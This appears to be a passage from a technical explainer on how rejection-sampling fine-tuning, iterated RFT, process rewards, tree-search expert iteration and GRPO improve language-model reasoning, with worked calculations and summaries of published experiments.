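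They also drew 64 responses from Qwen3-8B-Base and from its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The post-trained model had a higher quantile over most of the range, but both models had some problems with no correct response. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a problem with p = 0.001 would also get no correct response in 64 samples 94% of the time.

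### How process rewards avoid the barrier

Suppose the reward also shows whether a partial response is correct so far. The algorithm of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu first samples a whole response from the current policy. If that response is wrong, the algorithm builds a new one token by token. At each position it draws candidate tokens, on average half from the base model and half uniformly at random, until the reward shows that one is correct, and then moves on to the next position.

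With intermediate checks, the part of the computation that was proportional to k^N is proportional to N × k in the worst case. The ten-decision proof has N = 10 and k = 10, so k^N is 10 billion and N × k is 100. For the synthetic task, N × k is 4,096. A good base model can reduce the computation further. The reduction depends on the lowest probability the model gives to any single correct token, so a model can be a useful starting point even if it almost never completes a whole solution.

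Process rewards also help an RL method that generates every response from the beginning. Among 64 responses to the ten-decision prompt, about six get the first decision right, and on average fewer than one gets the first two right. An outcome reward scores all 64 zero. A process reward gives the six a higher score, and once the policy reliably gets the first decision right, about six responses in a later batch will also get the second right. In the synthetic experiment, ordinary RL with process rewards raised the average probability of a correct response at the four cluster centres where outcome rewards had failed.

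Several assumptions separate these results from real language models:

- Real prompts usually have many correct responses. If three of the ten options were acceptable at each decision, p would be 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, and a success would take about 170,000 samples instead of 10 billion.
- Training a real model normally changes its features as well as the last layer, which could help or hinder learning on other prompts.
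- The checker in the theory never makes a mistake. In a real proof, a step can be valid and still lead nowhere, and a learned process reward model will sometimes approve wrong steps. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently.
- The lower bounds describe the hardest cases that fit the assumptions, and ordinary mathematics problems may be easier.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the training data cover good responses well enough, learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from process rewards. This is compatible with the barrier because the result assumes the data already contain good responses. In the ten-decision example, outcome labels are enough to learn from a dataset that contains successful proofs, but they do not help a model produce the first one.

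*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that must collect their own data. It describes a two-step problem in which learning from outcome rewards takes a number of samples exponential in d, the number of reward parameters, while learning from step-by-step rewards takes about d²/ε². The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcome rewards when the possible policies pass through similar situations. Text generation can violate this condition badly. Every partial response is a new situation, so if all policies are allowed, the paper's measure of diversity grows exponentially with response length.

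### Cleverer exploration

Sampling from the current policy is a passive way to search, and RL theorists have designed methods that deliberately choose informative responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how far such methods could reduce the number of responses needed, with separate counts for those the model has to generate and those the reward source has to score.

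An algorithm can learn from few scored responses even when the base model has poor coverage, but it may have to generate many more. Foster and colleagues prove that unless an algorithm scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs can be as large as their measure of coverage, which is higher when coverage is worse. Their proof uses a single prompt with one hidden high-reward response. To find it, the algorithm can either search through possible settings of the model's parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or sample from the base model until the response appears.

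Their measure is the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of any response. They define the ideal policy as the one that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor cannot exceed e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, so even the ideal policy would give the ten-decision proof a probability of at most about 2 in a million.

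Foster and colleagues also present an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the amounts of generation and scoring close to their lower limits. In its first phase, it generates many pairs of responses from the base model and scores a pair only if it differs enough from those already scored. If coverage is worse, the algorithm has to generate more responses but not score more of them. This would be valuable when each score requires human work or a slow formal proof check. With a fast verifier, generation takes most of the compute, so the saving matters less.

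A final algorithm explores token by token but needs rewards only for complete responses. It samples continuations from chosen partial responses and learns the policy backwards from the last token. The computation it needs depends on how much the ideal policy raises the probability of each token. If that factor is at most 2 per token, the factor for a whole response of 100 tokens could still be 2^100, or about 10^30. The guarantee requires that the ideal policy's choice at each token follow a simple linear rule in known features, so that the algorithm can estimate the value of many partial responses from a few scored ones. Foster and colleagues regard the algorithm as a proof of concept. If the assumption holds, the algorithm can avoid the heavy sampling that rare responses otherwise require, without a separate check on every step.

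### When p changes

The 1/p argument applies to one prompt and a fixed policy. It gives the expected number of samples needed for a first success at the current value of p, but training on other prompts could raise p before the model finds one. Such gains can greatly increase the probability of a long solution because the probabilities of its decisions multiply. If practice on easier problems raised the probability of each of the ten decisions from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability of the whole proof would rise from one in 10 billion to one in 1,024, and 64 samples would have about a 6% chance of containing it.

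## What repeated selection can reach

In iterated RFT, a response too rare to appear in the first batch may appear in a later one because the model has improved. If every round worked perfectly, three rounds of 64 samples would match selecting once from 262,144 samples. How close a real model comes to this depends on what it learns about responses it has not sampled.

### The arithmetic of exact rounds

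Let F be the probability that one sample from the starting policy has a reward no higher than that of a given response. The best of n samples meets this condition only if all n do, which happens with probability F^n.

If each round of training reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, one sample from the new policy scores at or below the same reward with probability F^n. The best of n such samples does so with probability (F^n)^n, or F^(n²). After T rounds, the probability for one sample is F^(n^T), the same as for the best of n^T samples from the starting policy. The table applies this to a prompt with a success probability of one in a million and a reward that is always right.

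| Procedure | Samples drawn | Equivalent single selection | Success probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 64 | 64 | 64 | 0.0064% |
| One round of 192 | 192 | 192 | 0.019% |
| Two exact rounds of 64 | 128 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| Three exact rounds of 64 | 192 | 262,144 | 23% |

Sessa and colleagues use the identity to justify running many rounds with a small n, and they tested this on summarisation with a learned reward model. Models trained towards the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from a fixed starting policy stopped improving, and did so sooner for smaller n. Models trained towards the best of only 2 or 4 samples, but with the starting policy updated every 1,000 training steps, kept improving. The two approaches reached about the same reward for the same KL divergence.

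*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) derives the policy that exact rounds approach if they continue forever. For every response below the top reward, F is less than 1, so F^(n^T) shrinks to zero and only the highest-reward responses remain. No other policy beats this final one more than half the time. The proof requires the starting policy to give every response a probability above zero. Any language model meets this condition when it samples without truncation, but the probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem puts no limit on how many samples a real run would need.

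### What the identity assumes

A batch of 192 samples cannot contain as much information as 262,144 samples. The identity assumes that each round of training reproduces the whole best-of-64 distribution, including responses that were never sampled. If the correct responses to a prompt have a total probability of one in a million, the model has to learn to produce them 64 times as often, even though almost no run samples one.

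A model that only memorizes the selected responses cannot do this. The correct responses don't become more likely until the model samples one, so three rounds of 64 samples have at most a 192-in-a-million chance of producing one, and splitting the samples into rounds doesn't improve that chance.

A model that generalizes may do much better. Suppose the training set contains a million prompts of the same kind, each with a success probability of one in a million. The first round finds about 64 correct responses. If the model learns the method they share and then uses it with a probability of 64 in a million on every prompt, the second round finds about 4,100 correct responses and the third about 230,000. These are the numbers in the table, spread over a million prompts. A model that learned more from the first 64 examples would improve faster.

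Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a learner that generalizes in this way. Its policy depends on a weighted sum of known features, so feedback on one response changes the probability of others with similar features. They study repeated DPO rather than RFT, but it also alternates between sampling from the current policy and updating it. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy has better coverage than the previous one, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε then grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the worst case for a method that draws all its pairs from the starting policy. Both sample counts are also proportional to a measure of how badly the starting policy covers the target. Repetition therefore makes learning faster after the first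 informative batch, but getting that batch still takes many samples if the starting policy has poor coverage.

Without such generalization, only the total number of samples matters. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) bounds the gap in coverage after T rounds of K samples by its initial size times (1 − p_min)^(KT), where p_min is the smallest probability involved. The exponent is K times T, whereas the identity has K to the power T. If p_min is one in a million, 192 samples reduce the bound by 0.02%.

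### Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

In the ten-decision proof, where the model gets each decision right with probability 0.1, what repeated selection can reach depends heavily on the learner and the reward. Suppose first that a graded reward counts the correct decisions, wherever they occur. A typical response gets one right, and the best of 64 gets 3.7 right on average. The next table compares three learners after three rounds of 64 samples.

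| What the model learns from selected responses | Correct decisions on average | Probability of the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| The responses themselves, by heart | at most 4.2 | at most 192 in 10 billion |
| The exact best-of-64 distribution | 7.0 | 26 in a million |
| How often each decision was right, taken separately | 9.9 | 94% |

The model in the last row gets each decision right with probability 0.37 after the first round, 0.73 after the second and 0.99 after the third. It beats the identity because it combines correct decisions from different responses, even if no single response contained all ten. To estimate these frequencies, it needs many prompts that call for the same decisions, and the decisions must be independent. Real proofs only partly meet these conditions, so the 94% is optimistic.

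Repeated selection can make progress here because some responses are always better than others, long before any is correct. A verifier that checks only the final result scores all failed responses the same, so it gives selection no guidance until a response fully succeeds.

If a million developers each run three rounds of 64 samples on one prompt, and each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, about 192 developers will find a correct response. Training can then make that response nearly certain for them, while the others end with the model they started with. The average success probability can therefore rise about 192-fold, with all of the increase coming from those 192 or so developers' models.

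### Iterated RFT as expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between estimating the hidden part and fitting the model to that estimate. Singh and colleagues describe ReST-EM, their version of iterated RFT, as a form of EM in which we observe that the response succeeded but not which response it was.

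Let p be the success probability on one prompt, and let q be any distribution that contains only correct responses. Then

log p ≥ −KL(q ‖ policy)

where the right-hand side is minus the KL divergence of q from the current policy. The two sides are equal when q is the policy conditioned on success, because that distribution has a divergence of log(1/p).

The expectation step, or E-step, chooses this q. In practice, the developer samples responses and keeps the correct ones. The maximization step, or M-step, keeps q fixed and changes the model's parameters to reduce the divergence, which amounts to ordinary supervised training on the kept responses. The right-hand side equalled log p before training and cannot have fallen, so the new log p is at least as high as the old one. Over a set of prompts, the guarantee covers the average of log p, so performance on one prompt can get worse while others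 improve. The guarantee still holds if each round restarts from the base model, provided the retrained model fits the kept responses at least as well as the previous model did.

If both steps were exact and the model could represent any distribution, one round would be enough, because a policy conditioned on success never fails. Repetition helps because the steps are approximate. In the E-step, a finite batch contains no correct responses to the hardest prompts, but later rounds can find some if training on other prompts has raised p. The M-step uses a small dataset and a limited number of updates, and it can overfit. The guarantee also does not extend to prompts outside the training set.

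Yao and colleagues apply EM to mathematical reasoning, treating the written reasoning as the hidden variable between question and answer. The exact E-step gives every prompt the same weight, but drawing the same number of samples for each prompt does not. Their method estimates how often the model succeeds on each prompt and how strongly its correct responses would change the parameters, then allocates samples to reduce noise in the update. It converged two to four times faster than RAFT with equal sampling. The estimates still depend on successes, so the method cannot supply a correct response where sampling has found none.

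### Where the gains levelled off

Much of the published evidence on repeated RFT dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models much weaker than today's. Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and, separately, on 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, they drew 32 samples per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem. Test accuracy in mathematics rose over several rounds, with most of the gain in the first, but test accuracy in programming fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily for both, and Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, which would affect the smaller programming set more.

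Singh and colleagues also compared repetition with drawing more samples in a single round. One round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3% on the MATH test set, while the usual procedure reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Repetition therefore added 1.6 percentage points for the same number of samples. By the identity, three rounds of 32 samples per problem should have been equivalent to one round of 32,768, rather than one round of 96. Each condition was run only once, and they noticed signs of random variation between training runs that they lacked the resources to measure.

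The improvement was largest on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and smaller on problems it solved less often. This is consistent with the all-or-nothing case, in which a prompt contributes only after the model has solved it.

Other experiments reached a plateau after a similar number of rounds. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that models filtering their own responses usually stopped improving after two or three rounds, regardless of capacity, unless they received new information. A likely cause was that the model settled on the same wrong answer to certain questions. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) varied the number of samples for four models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. With few samples, the training sets became mostly basic problems and reasoning got worse. With more samples, performance rose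 for about three rounds and then stopped. Adding a reference solution for every unsolved problem improved results across the models and sample sizes, which suggests that a lack of correct solutions to train on was a large part of the problem.

### Expert iteration with tree search

Board-game programs have gone much further with expert iteration, in which a network imitates the stronger play found by a tree search.

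Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated games for each move on a 9×9 Hex board. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position, and its result updates the estimated value of every move it followed. They trained a network to predict how often the search explored each move. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without it, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

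The search limits how well the network can play after each round, because even a perfect imitation would only match it. The improved network then guides the next search, which raises the limit. Later networks comfortably beat early searches, even though the networks chose moves without looking ahead. When both methods started from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE, and its results varied little over five training runs. The final search program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move.

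AlphaZero applied a continuous version of the loop to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with a randomly initialized network and only the rules of each game. The network learned to match the move probabilities returned by the search and to predict who would win. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

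Search has several advantages over choosing among complete responses:

- It selects at every move. Choosing among n candidates for a complete response can raise its probability at most n-fold, but choosing among n candidates at each of m steps can raise it up to n^m times. For ten candidates and ten steps, the limit is 10 billion.
- It can try moves that the network dislikes. The Hex search tried every legal move in the current position at least once, so the network could never rule one out completely.
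- It does not have to wait for a finished game to judge a position. In AlphaZero a value estimate, learned from earlier games, lets the search abandon a weak line early.
- Self-play always provides some successes. When two equally matched players meet in a game without draws, each wins half the time, even if both play at random. A language model working on a hard proof has no such supply of early successes.

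These advantages depend on the quality of the value estimates. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy as long as the estimates are accurate enough for the current policy. A robotics experiment in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) separates the effect of the value estimates from that of the policy. Over two rounds of imitating a tree search, the policy's own success rate rose from 13.3% to 20.0% and then 46.7%. With the first-round policy held fixed, replacing the first value estimate with the second raised success from 40.0% to 66.7%. Better value estimates seem to have mattered about as much as better policies, though the test set may have been small, since all of these rates are multiples of one fifteenth.

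Selection over short stretches is a compromise between a full tree search and choosing among complete responses. The program in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) draws 100 candidate actions, simulates the first 20 timesteps of each and discards those that fail. It ranks the rest by simulated reward plus a value network's estimate of later reward. The attempt still fails if all 100 candidates fail in simulation.

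A simulator can compute the exact result of a chess move or, within its accuracy, the result of a robot's action. To evaluate a partial proof or program, the developer needs a process reward or a learned value estimate, and its errors affect which paths the search follows. Singh and colleagues named planning and search with language models as a promising way to improve their E-step, but they did not try it.

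### How repetition narrows the model

Selection narrows a policy by design when the reward ranks responses. After one exact round of best-of-64 selection, the top 6.4% of responses are more likely than they were under the original policy, and after three rounds only about the top 0.005% are. If two good methods score equally, both survive, but a method that scores slightly lower disappears even if it would have been a better starting point for a harder problem.

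A verifier that returns only right or wrong does not favour one correct method over another, but methods can still disappear by chance. Suppose the developer keeps ten correct solutions per problem, and 5% of the model's correct solutions use an unusual method. The probability that none of the ten uses it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If that happens, a model that copies the frequencies among the ten will stop using the method on that problem, and the next round cannot select it. On average, the chance that two correct solutions use different methods falls by a tenth each round, for a total drop of 27% after three rounds and 65% after ten. Biologists call this process genetic drift. Real models lose variety more slowly if the method also appears in solutions to other problems.

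*Progress or Regress?* (2024) measured this loss over repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Variety in wording and meaning fell steadily among both correct and incorrect answers, although DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning. However, a model can lose variety in wording and still solve every problem it could solve before. For PaLM 2-L, ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, so coverage did not fall in that range. The gain over the base model was usually largest at k = 1, so most of the benefit was greater reliability.

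As precautions, their procedure kept at most ten solutions per problem and started each round of training from the base model, so that parameter changes did not accumulate. Compared with continuing from the latest model, restarting gave similar results on APPS and clearly better results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training set. Restarting does not recover solutions that the latest model no longer produces, because that model still generates the new training data.

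Keeping data from earlier rounds addresses this problem. Anthony and colleagues found that adding each new set of Hex moves to the old ones worked much better than starting a new dataset every round, partly because they could then update the network more often. Keeping all the data worked slightly better than keeping only the most recent moves. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality* weights data from j rounds earlier by 0.8^j, so data from three rounds back count about half as much as new data.

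Yang and colleagues analyse a related remedy that mixes some of the starting policy back in after every round. Exact selection then settles on a policy that trades a higher win rate against divergence from the starting policy, rather than one that produces only the top responses. The amount of mixing sets the balance. *DIVE* (2025) instead chooses training examples partly for their variety. On six measures, its outputs were more diverse than those of ordinary repeated training, and the difference grew with each round.

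Another approach is to keep selecting among several responses after training, so that the improvement doesn't all have to come from a single response. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training a model specifically for best-of-n selection, in which the developer draws n samples for each answer and uses the best one. As n grows, the model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, since only one of the n has to succeed.

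## What reinforcement learning does with the same samples

Iterated RFT and RL both sample from a changing model and score its outputs. RL also trains on the failures, and it usually draws new samples far more often. If every update could average over unlimited fresh samples, training on successes alone would change the model in exactly the same way as training on failures alone, so failures would add no information that successes lack. The methods differ in practice because real training departs from these conditions in several ways.

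### The gradient identity

Take one prompt and a reward of 1 or 0, so that the expected reward equals the success probability p. Write π(y) for the probability of response y, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Since p is the sum of π(y) over the correct responses,

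∇p = sum over correct responses of π(y) × ∇log π(y)

This is the policy gradient, which REINFORCE estimates from samples. Supervised training on correct responses follows the average of ∇log π(y) among them. Each correct response makes up a share π(y)/p of the successes, so that average equals ∇p divided by p. Therefore:

policy gradient = p × gradient of training on correct responses only

For a single prompt the two updates point the same way and differ only in length.

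The result for failures follows from the fact that the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the same fact when they note that REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every response should leave the policy unchanged. Moving the wrong responses to the other side of the equation gives

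∇p = − sum over wrong responses of π(y) × ∇log π(y)

Giving each failure a reward of −1 and each success 0 therefore produces the same expected update as giving each success +1 and each failure 0. Using +1 for successes and −1 for failures doubles the expected update.

In the divisor problem, for example, suppose the model simply chooses among the four final answers with the probabilities observed earlier, and has one adjustable score for each answer. The table gives the change in each score, in units of the learning rate.

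| Final answer | Probability | After one sampled 91 (reward 1) | After one sampled 55 (reward −1) | Average, successes only | Average, failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 (correct) | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.188 | +0.188 |
| 55 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.625 | −0.094 | −0.094 |
| 97 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.063 | −0.063 |
| 81 | 0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.031 | −0.031 |

When the model samples the wrong answer 55, training raises the score of the correct answer, but it also raises the scores of the wrong answers 97 and 81. These unwanted increases cancel out only on average, because the model sometimes samples 97 and 81 too, and training then lowers their scores.

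### Noise in a finite batch

With few samples, the accuracy of the estimate matters. The next table gives the mean squared length of an update computed from one sample, assuming for simplicity that ∇log π(y) has length 1 for every response. The average update is the same in every column, so a larger number means more noise.

| p | Successes only | Failures only | Both, after subtracting p from the reward |
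|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

When successes are rare, failures give very little information about where the successes are. At p = 0.01, training on failures would need about 100 times as many samples as training on successes for the same precision. At p = 0.9, failures are more informative than successes, because each one is an example of something the model still gets wrong. Subtracting p from the reward combines the estimates from successes and failures, with weight 1 − p on successes and p on failures, and is less noisy than either estimate alone. GRPO approximates this by subtracting the group's average reward.

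Noise can also reduce the variety of methods a model uses. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a problem, each with probability 0.1. Training on a success with one method raises that method's score by 0.9 and lowers the other's by 0.1, so whichever method happens to be sampled first has an advantage in later batches. Training on a failure raises both scores by 0.1 and leaves the methods' relative probabilities unchanged. Training on successes is therefore more likely than training on failures to lose methods at random, as happens when iterated RFT makes a model narrower.

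### Using a batch more than once

The identity requires samples from the current policy, but after one update the samples come from an older one. RL methods correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. This correction becomes unreliable when the ratio is far from 1, so these methods clip it. With a common limit of 20%, if a token in a successful response had a probability of 0.01 at sampling time, raising it above 0.012 doesn't improve the objective further until the next batch, while a token that started at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore restrains increases for rare tokens in successful responses more than for common ones.

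Ordinary RFT makes several passes over the same kept responses without this correction. Its gradient points in the same direction as the policy gradient at the first update, but the two can diverge after that.

### How much each prompt counts

With many prompts, the factor in front of ∇p matters because it decides which prompts dominate the total.

| p | REINFORCE | GRPO, groups of eight | GRPO, very large groups | RFT, one correct response kept per prompt |
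|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The RFT column describes the first update and assumes that the developer samples until the model produces a correct response. If RFT instead keeps every correct response from a fixed number of samples, hard prompts supply fewer examples, so the factor becomes the same for all prompts, as in REINFORCE.

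GRPO's factor comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In very large groups it equals 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives much more weight to prompts the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In groups of eight, many of those prompts produce identical rewards and contribute nothing. The factor then varies only between 1.9 and 2.6, so with small groups the division changes the balance between prompts rather little.

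The original GRPO also divides a response's advantage equally among its tokens, so it penalizes each token less in a longer failure. An advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.0058 per token in a 100-token failure and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this encourages long failures. In their experiments on an arithmetic puzzle, incorrect responses grew substantially longer when training included failures, but stayed about as long as correct ones when it used only successes.

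### Successes only, with fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues tested how much the incorrect responses add to training. They trained two models on mathematics problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each iteration, they sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained only on the correct responses, and RAFT++ added the probability-ratio correction and clipping. All methods resampled from the current model, so their RAFT was much closer to RL than a single round of RFT is. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

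| Method | Responses used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | successes | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | successes | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | successes and failures | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | both, from prompts with mixed results | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | both, from prompts with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. Like RAFT, it ignored every failure, so most of RAFT's shortfall came from how it reused its samples. Clipping was essential to the gain, since the probability-ratio correction alone did worse than plain RAFT.

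RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 iterations, and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible tokens, had dropped much faster than GRPO's. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept the entropy steadier on the LLaMA model and improved later results, which supports the view that a loss of variety was limiting RAFT++.

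Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's better performance than REINFORCE to how it handles prompts for which every response is wrong. Their REINFORCE gives each failure a reward of −1, so an all-wrong prompt still changes the model, whereas GRPO ignores it. On the LLaMA model, removing such prompts from REINFORCE clearly raised the reward during training. Removing all-correct prompts or dividing by the standard deviation had little effect. The noise calculation predicts that training on all-wrong prompts does harm, because at very low p an update from failures is almost entirely noise.

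In the same experiment, a version of REINFORCE that subtracted each prompt's average reward did not improve the reward and moved further from the initial model, even though the subtraction also makes an all-wrong prompt contribute nothing. Dropping all-wrong prompts helped, but it may not be the whole reason for GRPO's advantage. Xiong and colleagues ran the ablation only on the smaller model.

Samineni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the algebra of GRPO. They show that when all tokens share one right-or-wrong reward, GRPO becomes weighted supervised training that raises the likelihood of successes and lowers that of failures. They compared it with simpler training on fresh samples that gave successes and failures equal weight. They tested both methods on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach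 a target. The figures are test accuracies in percent for two small Qwen2.5 models.

| Training signal | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Failures only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, equal weight | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |

Equal weights came close to GRPO in three of the four cases and fell 5.5 points short in the other. On larger models the gap was small, and neither method was consistently ahead. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with equal weights and 92.1% with GRPO, while a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 83.7% with equal weights and 82.4% with GRPO.

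Samineni and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO is RL in name only. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because raising the likelihood of newly sampled successes and lowering that of newly sampled failures is a policy gradient. Their more useful point is that this kind of RL, like RFT, searches by sampling whole responses, without identifying which step earned the reward.

### What failures contribute

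Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of training on failures in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling eight fresh responses per problem in each batch. One version updated the model only on successes. Another updated it only on failures, so it never directly rewarded a correct answer. Accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 74.1% with successes only and to 75.7% with failures only, compared with 76.3% for GRPO.

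The larger difference was in variety. Training on successes quickly lowered the model's entropy, and its pass@256 on MATH fell from 96.9% to 91.2%. Training on failures kept entropy near its original level and pass@256 at 96.9%. Zhu and colleagues explain this with the token-level version of the update in the divisor table. Training on a success raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Training on a failure lowers the probability of the sampled token and redistributes it among the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Once the model has mastered a problem, there are no failures left to train on, while training on successes keeps reinforcing the same answers.

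Another version trained on both successes and failures but gave successes only a tenth of the weight of failures. It reached 76.6% on MATH and kept pass@256 at 96.7%. By the gradient identity, this reweighting doesn't change the direction of the expected update, because equal weights give 2 × ∇p and the new weights give 1.1 × ∇p. The benefit must therefore come from step size, finite samples, batch reuse or clipping.

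In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without a long "thinking" phase. They trained it with thinking switched off. Training only on its correct answers did not improve it, but training only on its incorrect answers brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it reached with thinking switched on. The model already had the ability, and lowering the probability of its usual short answers was enough for the model to use it.

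Training on failures does little to promote a correct response that the model almost never produces. In a model with a separate score for each response, one failure raises the score of a correct response by an amount proportional to that response's probability. If the probability is one in a million, it would take about a million failures to make the response even a few times more likely. Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude that training on failures refines what the model knows rather than introducing entirely new behaviours.

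Training on failures alone has other limits. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, performance declined after several hundred updates, but it did not when successes were also given a small weight. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, both Qwen2.5 models scored zero on Countdown after training on failures alone. Both had started with low accuracy on that task, and failures provide little guidance when accuracy is low. Low accuracy cannot be the full explanation, though, because the smaller model also started very low on GSM8K and still learned well from failures.

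The kind of failure may also matter. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* distinguished systematic errors from occasional slips. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning to use as negative examples.

### GRPO against one round of RFT

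In their comparisons, Xiong, Samineni and their colleagues gave the successes-only method fresh samples throughout. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) compared GRPO with basic RFT, where all samples come from the base model. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before any training.

The task consists of generated problems whose answer is a single whole number. In one hard example, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and find the lower median, which is 652. Chaudhry sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and called a problem easy if at least six were correct and hard if at most one was. The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved between one and seven times out of eight.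 The curated set tests whether GRPO outperforms RFT only because it ignores prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. If so, RFT should catch up when trained on this set.

For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 responses per problem, removed exact duplicates, kept every remaining correct one, and chose the best of nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each training set. Chaudhry ran GRPO with a recipe from earlier work, without tuning it. GRPO took 300 steps, each with eight fresh responses to each of eight problems, for 19,200 responses. Iterated RFT ran for three rounds on the curated set, with 64 responses per problem in each round. Except for the controls and the base model, every result is an average over three training runs.

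| Training | Test accuracy | Average accuracy of sampled responses | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, curated set | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Iterated RFT, curated set | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, curated set | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, reward for answer format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

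Test accuracy here means accuracy under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each position. GRPO beat RFT by 10.9 points on the curated set. It also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set, where both methods had the same number of samples. RFT improved sampled responses but barely changed greedy accuracy. That improvement may have come from formatting, since a reward that ignored correctness improved sampled responses more.

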